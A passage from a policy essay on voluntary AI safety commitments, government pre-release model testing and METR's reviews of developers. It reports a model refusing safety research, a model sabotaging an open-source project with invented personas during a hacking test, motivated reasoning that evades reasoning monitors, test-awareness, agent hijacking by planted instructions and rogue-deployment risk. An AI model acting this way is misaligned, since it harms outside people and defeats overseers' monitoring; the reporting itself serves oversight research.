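The case for waiting depends on a strict law. If the law would demand an effort of only 5, waiting cannot reach a threshold of 9 either. A weak bill also reduces what the firm will offer. If complying with it would cost 30 instead of 120, the firm would promise an effort of at most 2.7 when the chance of the law is 0.25. Karnofsky observes that the most promising AI laws mostly require a company to have a policy, which is a problem both for waiting and for seeking voluntary commitments.

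A weak law could make AI systems less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, if the law sets a minimum below the safety level the companies would have chosen anyway, the first company cuts its investment until the system only just complies.

### A public that might organise

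In these models the threat comes from a regulator or a legislature. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett trace it back to the public in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000; model circulated in a 1998 working paper). Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether it is worth the effort to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they do, they compete with the firms to influence the law. Firms that want to avoid this contest cut just enough pollution to keep consumers from organising.

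How much firms must offer to keep the public from pushing for a law depends on how hard it is for people to organise. If it is very hard, firms face no threat and do nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more. If it becomes easy enough, keeping the public quiet may cost firms more than it is worth, and they may then make no voluntary effort and fight the law instead. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI make it easier for people to organise around AI, as do rules that require developers to publish their safety frameworks. In this model, making it easier to organise improves voluntary offers up to a point, even if the campaigners never speak to a developer.

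Maxwell and colleagues checked their prediction against American data on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not then regulate. Total releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Membership is only an indirect measure of the threat of regulation. People who care about the environment may also choose to live in cleaner states, but the researchers used a statistical method to allow for this, so the result is reasonable support for the model.

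They also argue that consumers gain when voluntary effort heads off a law. This holds only if the early effort would not weaken consumers' position in a later contest, and the gain includes the lobbying costs they save. Consumers can gain even if firms don't cut pollution by the right amount. The threshold of effort that keeps the public from lobbying for a law could be far below the effort needed to make a technology safe, particularly when the public cannot easily judge the danger.

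### Rivals, foreign developers and uncertain harm

The basic model has only one firm, but a frontier developer also has rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing. If lost customers add 14 to the cost of any promise the firm in the worked example makes alone, it will accept at most 4 instead of 5.5. A law that binds every developer would avoid much of that loss, so some developers might prefer it to a promise of their own. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* describes cases in which regulation improves safety and leaves both companies better off, because it commits each of them to something neither would do alone.

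*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains by arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common limit on the computing power they put into research. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

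Gan's model also complicates the case for modest measures when risk falls steadily as safety knowledge accumulates. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, while the common rule on research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The scenario is illustrative and the 75 per cent is assumed, but someone who believes that risk falls gradually could still reasonably reject a deal that improves safety work without slowing development.

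A developer's position in the race may also matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A developer that is behind might therefore refuse terms that the leader would accept, however likely a law is. Penalties, which the White House accord lacks, could help. In the race model of *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes when other developers or an institution punish those who break them.

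Foreign competitors complicate both options. Even a strict national law may not bind developers abroad, so it might not produce the full effort of 10 across the industry. Legislators may also be more reluctant to act if they expect other countries to do less. That would make the law less likely, so domestic developers would offer less.

The pollution models assume that everyone can measure effort and knows roughly how much it helps. Regulators can weigh chemical releases, but nobody has a comparable unit for AI safety, and tests of dangerous capabilities have often been inconclusive. A serious accident could make a law much more likely within weeks. A catastrophe could also happen before any law passes, whereas a pollution regulator whose bill fails can usually try again. People who expect dangerous models soon therefore have more reason to want some protection now, but a promise that only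 delays the law would also do them more harm.

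## Government access to models before release

Early access to models is the most concrete benefit governments can gain from keeping developers cooperative. No general law in Britain or the United States obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so both countries' safety institutes have had to ask for access. The term "pre-deployment access" covers several separate permissions, so two institutes that both have it may be able to find very different things.

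### What testers may be allowed to do

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers may receive an earlier snapshot, and their findings may not apply to the version the public gets. Testers may also receive either the model alone or the finished product. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) defines a model as the trained network, and a system as that network built into an application with its own interface, data and safety filters. One model can underlie many systems with different risks. A test of a chatbot could therefore miss a danger that appears only when a customer connects the same model to its email or payroll.

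The number of days testers have with a model limits how often they can repeat a test. In July 2026 AISI set Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking challenge 43 times. In nine of those runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If every run carries the same risk, a tester with time for only five runs would miss this behaviour about 31 per cent of the time. Even with ten runs, a tester would miss a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 43 about 79 per cent of the time.

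To measure what a model can do, testers need a version without safeguards. But if they have only that version, they learn nothing about the filters that will protect the public, including how easily someone could get around them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and outsiders may see all of it, a summary or nothing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) could read all of it for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to the July test. In their experiments, Anthropic's newer model Opus 5.5 behaved much better than its predecessors. But it also wrote more often in its reasoning that somebody might be testing its conduct, which the researchers could not have seen from its actions alone. They think this may explain part of the improvement.

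Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. It can remove a model's habit of refusing, or bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model, so testers who aren't allowed to are likely to underestimate what a thief could get from it. Testers may also need to know how the developer trained the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5's safety training had carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks, but checking this would have required detailed information about the training.

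Finally, someone decides who may read and publish the results. For the follow-up, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. A developer can also allow a thorough test on condition that the results stay private. The developer may then fix what the testers found, but legislators and the public learn nothing from the test.

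### Britain after the Bletchley summit

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists Google DeepMind among the partners of the institute that would do the testing, but nobody published detailed terms.

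Five months later Politico reported that most of the companies had not followed through. Only London-based Google DeepMind had given AISI access before a release, according to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

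Access then improved. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced results for models that were already public, but UK AISI later mentioned several pre-deployment tests. By September 2025, Anthropic was describing much deeper cooperation. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, government researchers had received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information and data from its classifiers. It is unclear why the companies became more willing. Politico's story may have embarrassed them, but AISI had also become more useful to them, with more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

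The government has not said which developers cooperate. In a parliamentary question in January 2026, it was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", according to the copy of the exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer that refuses access therefore faces little public criticism unless somebody leaks the refusal.

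In September 2026, somebody leaked that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month without giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Financial Times, which broke the story, described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Claude 3 is an earlier example, so this was the first known gap since Anthropic had begun to cooperate regularly. Anthropic gave no public reason. In the same weeks, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

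On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official who told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

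AISI lost the weeks of access before some of the launches, but it was still able to study these companies' new models afterward. Its follow-up to the July test, published in October, included results for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all with their full reasoning visible and their hacking filters off.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the loss would extend beyond Britain, because AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

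### The American agreements

The American institute's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for access to models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking a contract.

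In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older ones to suit the administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

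NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government may take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased state-of-the-art models.

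Neither announcement sets a minimum number of days for testing, and neither mentions fine-tuning or access to a model's written reasoning. The stated purpose shifted from safety risks in general in 2024 towards national security and international competition in 2026. The 2026 announcement also leaves out the British institute.

The May agreements came one day after reports that the administration was considering stricter oversight, including mandatory government clearance before release. That timing would fit bargaining models of voluntary agreements, in which a company concedes more when a law is more likely. But OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 without any such threat, and three companies could hardly have negotiated their May agreements in a day.

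President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary, which made it milder than those reports had suggested. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo. CAISI would probably keep testing models for the government, but it was no longer clear whether it could make its findings public.

The government went further that month, imposing export restrictions that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to get the restrictions lifted. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first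 time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that voluntary early access was becoming closer to a condition for release.

These episodes make it harder to claim that the American government's access to models rests on developers' consent. Anthropic's offer of more access was voluntary in that no statute required it, but the company made it while the government was blocking its foreign sales. The offer therefore isn't good evidence of what a developer will give a tester who can offer only goodwill in return.

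### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the voluntary tests were ready. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework met the June order's deadline. The tests measure how well the most advanced American models can hack. Officials described no tests for biological weapons or for models that escape control, two other dangers that appear in companies' own safety frameworks.

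Most of the details about the voluntary testing framework that matter to outsiders are not public. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not explain how the government would report results or what measures it would use. The White House also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies came to Washington on 4 August to review the draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it to anyone except companies that might take part.

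OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape the terms by reviewing an earlier draft and sending joint comments. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that one of their requests was to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Without the text of the terms, outsiders can't tell whether the request is a harmless convenience or would let a company put a model in front of some users before the government has examined it.

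Prominent groups on the left and the right wrote a joint letter asking for the framework's release. In it, they warned that unaccountable governance of such a technology would probably erode public trust. The framework was still secret on 9 September, when Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on the letter.

### What the tests found

The best-documented repairs concern OpenAI's 2025 products. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user on the web, and found two previously unreported security flaws. An attacker could combine ordinary software weaknesses with "agent hijacking", planting instructions in material the agent will read. In certain conditions, this let the attacker take remote control for the length of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws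 within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

AISI tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI versions trained to be helpful without refusing, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the products, retraining classifiers and altering how it enforced its policies. An outsider with an ordinary account could have found some of these weaknesses, but could not have read the monitor's reasoning about each attempt.

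In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, though the snapshot often refused to help with the research. That result is useful to a developer that plans to give such work to its models. In April 2026, AISI also published a test of an early version of Mythos, which was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

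The most serious findings came from the July 2026 test, run after Mythos 5's release. To compare two practice networks, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It left the internet connected and turned off the developers' hacking filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions over four days, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

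In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI accepted part of the blame because it had misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared impossible within the rules, had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and had not monitored the runs live.

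Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers showed it the same evidence and asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

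Mistaken identity therefore doesn't fully explain what the model did. The researchers favour "motivated reasoning", in which a model adopts bad arguments that let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, from more than one company, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct may therefore miss it, since a monitor may accept the same false excuse.

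After the incident, AISI stopped granting internet access by default in its hacking tests, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and tightened containment and monitoring. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. AISI may deserve little credit for that drop, because Mythos 5.1 came out only four weeks after AISI first reported the incident. Anthropic had also found similar problems without AISI. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported by the company on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

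### Whether dependence makes testers mild

Much of this knowledge required permissions that only a developer can give. AISI said it could switch off the developers' filters because it was a "trusted testing partner", and a company can withdraw its trust. A tester worried about losing access to the next model might choose gentler tests, word a finding cautiously, or report it only to the company. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) describes a related problem for independent researchers. Developers control who gets into their access programmes, so they can favour work that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Governments are in a stronger position than independent researchers because they can legislate, buy products and restrict exports.

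There is no public evidence that AISI or CAISI has softened or withheld a finding to keep a developer's goodwill. AISI's handling of the July incident suggests the opposite. It published its first report a week after discovering the problem, named the models, and described conduct embarrassing for Anthropic. It asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, which was fair given how much its own mistakes had contributed. Its October report was more severe and found that Mythos 5 produced invalid justifications more often than any other model in the study. AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR so that an outside organisation could check its account.

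Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI came four weeks after that first report. Retaliation seems a less likely explanation than the American request to hold back the next models, especially if, as the official said, the same policy applied to every new model. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic has neither explained the decision nor connected it with AISI's findings. Anthropic also worked closely with AISI on the October investigation. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release even though AISI had criticised one of OpenAI's models too, but that criticism was much lighter, so the comparison is weak evidence. The timing could still make Anthropic's decision look like a punishment, and other testers may become more careful as a result.

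Unpublished results are harder to assess than mildly worded ones. CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations but did not give the results. A missing result might have been reassuring, or it might have been alarming and therefore classified. The pressure for secrecy here seems to come at least as much from the government as from the companies, because the White House chose not to publish its framework. The British minister's refusal to name the developers that cooperate also makes assessment harder, since people who don't know that a test took place can't notice that its report is missing.

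The changes that followed these tests were also easy for companies to accept. OpenAI had good reason to welcome news of a flaw that it could fix in a day. A tester's independence would come under more pressure if a result called for delaying a major launch by several months, and none of these tests led to such a delay. It is fair to argue, in favor of engagement, that consent gets safeguards repaired, but there is much less evidence that it would allow a government to stop a dangerous release.

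Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Narayan had defended the voluntary system in August, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that he did not rule out a law. With a legal right of access, testers would not have to fear that a developer might refuse them next time. The law would also have to require governments to publish their findings, because a government with full access can still withhold them.

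## Evaluators who write safety frameworks with developers

In co-design, an outside body and a developer jointly draft the safety framework that will bind the developer. METR, unlike AISI and CAISI, designed the form that most safety frameworks now take, and it has since become the best-known outside reviewer of how companies apply them.

| Arrangement | Who drafts? | Who can veto? | Who can publish disagreement? |
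|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company | The company | The outsider, except about confidential material |
| Contract testing | The tester writes up its results; the company writes the framework | The company, if the contract lets it approve the write-up | The tester, as far as the contract allows |
| Audit | The auditor writes an opinion, using a standard that somebody else set | Nobody, if the auditor is independent | The auditor |
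| Co-design | The company and the outside body | The company, which has to adopt the text | Either, but the outsider would be criticising its own draft |

True audits are rare in frontier AI because there is little to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

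### How METR drafted the template

In September 2023 METR was a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It announced on 19 September that it would become a separate organisation, and published its RSP proposal a week later. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter, now METR's president, for help with framing and language. Karnofsky later said he had helped develop the idea and pitch it.

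In a loose form of co-design, METR offered developers sample language for each of five components, and each company decided how much of it to keep when writing its own policy. Anthropic's policy graded models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and required stricter safeguards at each level. Christiano's October 2023 review of that policy allows a rough comparison with METR's sample language.

| Component | What METR wanted a policy to settle | Anthropic's first policy, as Christiano described it |
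|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which test results would make further scaling unsafe | Specific results that would move a model to ASL-3 |
| Protections | Which safeguards are needed to contain the risk | At ASL-3, security that would probably stop criminals from stealing the weights and make theft expensive for states |
| Evaluation | How to catch early warning signs promptly | Concrete tests, though "extremely rough and preliminary" |
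| Response | Whether the developer is prepared to pause | No scaling past ASL-3 until the board has approved a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it |
| Accountability | How outsiders can check compliance, and how to prevent rushed or hidden changes | Board approval and publication of any change, but no effective independent oversight |

Anthropic followed the template most closely on limits. Christiano thought the ASL-3 threshold was well over 90 per cent likely to take effect before an irreversible catastrophe. The policy was weakest on accountability, which requires a company to give up some control. He noted that nobody had yet worked out the security audits outsiders would need to trust Anthropic's protections.

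Other companies kept less of METR's template. Several of the frameworks that METR later compared lacked capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, both core components of the template.

### Where acceptability shaped the text

METR wrote that it had designed responsible scaling policies as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves", rather than for policymakers. A voluntary policy cannot impose penalties, and METR's template left each company to run its own tests and judge the results. METR also worried about tests that constantly raised false alarms, which would have taken up companies' time and made the policies unpopular.

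Some of the text was much less welcoming to developers. METR suggested that an RSP might commit its developer to pausing indefinitely if an AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to an AI that could. Karnofsky now thinks the drafters asked for too much, and wrote in 2026 that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had expected people to treat later changes to a policy as dishonourable.

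METR's expertise also shaped the template. One of the template's two worked examples was autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to acquire resources and copy itself, which was a subject of METR's research. The whole scheme also depends on tests for dangerous capabilities, which are METR's speciality. It is therefore unsurprising that METR proposed them, but the proposal also made METR's own work more important.

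### The continuation clause

The clearest concession to developers is the clause that lets them continue past their own limits if they judge their rivals too dangerous and have tried all other remedies. METR included it because it feared that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead, which could make the world more dangerous.

The developer itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Suppose two companies each find a dangerous capability, and each would stop if the other did. If each expects the other to carry on, both can invoke the clause and continue, although both would have preferred to stop. The clause gives neither company a way to find out what the other would do.

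In return, METR asked the developer to admit to its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, but did not ask it to tell the public.

The clause still has a reasonable defence, because without it a company that feared its rivals might refuse to adopt any policy, or might interpret its test results generously to avoid reaching a limit. Even under the clause, the company has to test its models and protect them. Karnofsky still thinks it is a mistake to make responsible developers slow down alone. He would now tone down the language about immediate danger, because he had wrongly imagined a single risk threshold that everyone would recognise when a company crossed it. If a company's test results are ambiguous, it may never reach the point where the clause requires it to admit anything.

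### The October 2023 edit

METR revised the proposal on 26 October 2023, a month after publishing it and a few days before the Bletchley summit. In the revised introduction, METR wrote that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and does not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It explained in a footnote that some readers had worried METR would appear to recommend RSPs in place of regulation, or in place of an immediate global pause if one were achievable. It added that its staff had different views on these questions, and linked to separate statements by Christiano and Beth Barnes, METR's founder.

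The edit shows that public criticism could change the text after publication. It placed very little burden on developers, since the footnote describes a change to one paragraph about how RSPs relate to regulation and mentions no new requirements for companies. The warning mattered more to legislators, who might otherwise have taken a template for voluntary commitments as an expert view of what the law should require.

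### Money, secrecy and the right to publish

METR states on its website that it takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. The ban on employee donations addresses a risk that Anthropic's newly rich employees could become the main donors to independent reviewers. METR's supporters include charitable foundations and AISI, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

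METR could therefore survive financially if Anthropic stopped cooperating, but it would lose access to internal data and unreleased models. It would also lose free tokens (the units in which companies sell use of their models), which METR describes as significant.

Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and better-established industries. Paid work could support many more evaluators than donations can, but each would then need to keep a client happy.

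Rules about money do not cover friendships between evaluators and AI company employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

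Confidentiality creates another kind of dependence. METR (2026) describes a policy under which staff sort information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. The policy covers METR's access to models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the rules also make it hard for outsiders to tell what unpublished information METR holds.

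The right to publish has varied between projects. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the published report left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist of assurances. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of these redactions affected its conclusions.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could remove their own non-public information from it. METR also would not tell the public if a company withdrew before approving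 the use of its information.

METR openly described its concessions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. METR linked these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies, although a careful researcher might leave out a weak claim about anyone.

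As late as October 2026, Anthropic could veto an entire METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this right in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and reported that Anthropic had not used it or redacted anything. They made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter their conclusions. They expected different terms for future work.

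Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

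### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its current models is acceptable, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, METR asked for more evidence, and both organisations revised their documents several times. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

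This back-and-forth can improve a company's report before the public sees it. It also means the reviewer helps shape the document it is judging, much as METR did with the RSP template.

METR was more critical the following spring. It wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In earlier research, METR had found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

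Anthropic had also relied on internal tests and monitoring that it did not publish. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's most thorough work inside a developer, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

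Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

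In its RSP, Anthropic set a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold applies if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August report, the company had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could compare that statement with the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of its leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

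The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

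Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

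Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since revealing how to speed up AI research could intensify the race between developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its RSP, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

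METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half. In its model, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46 per cent. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, much of the gain would come from the extra computing power. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is a different input. An outsider can make Tadepalli's argument from public information, but cannot test it against the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

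Even some METR staff had to rely on the public version, including Cotra (2026), who concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but suggested that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. Congress could then examine the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

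### Knowledge and independence

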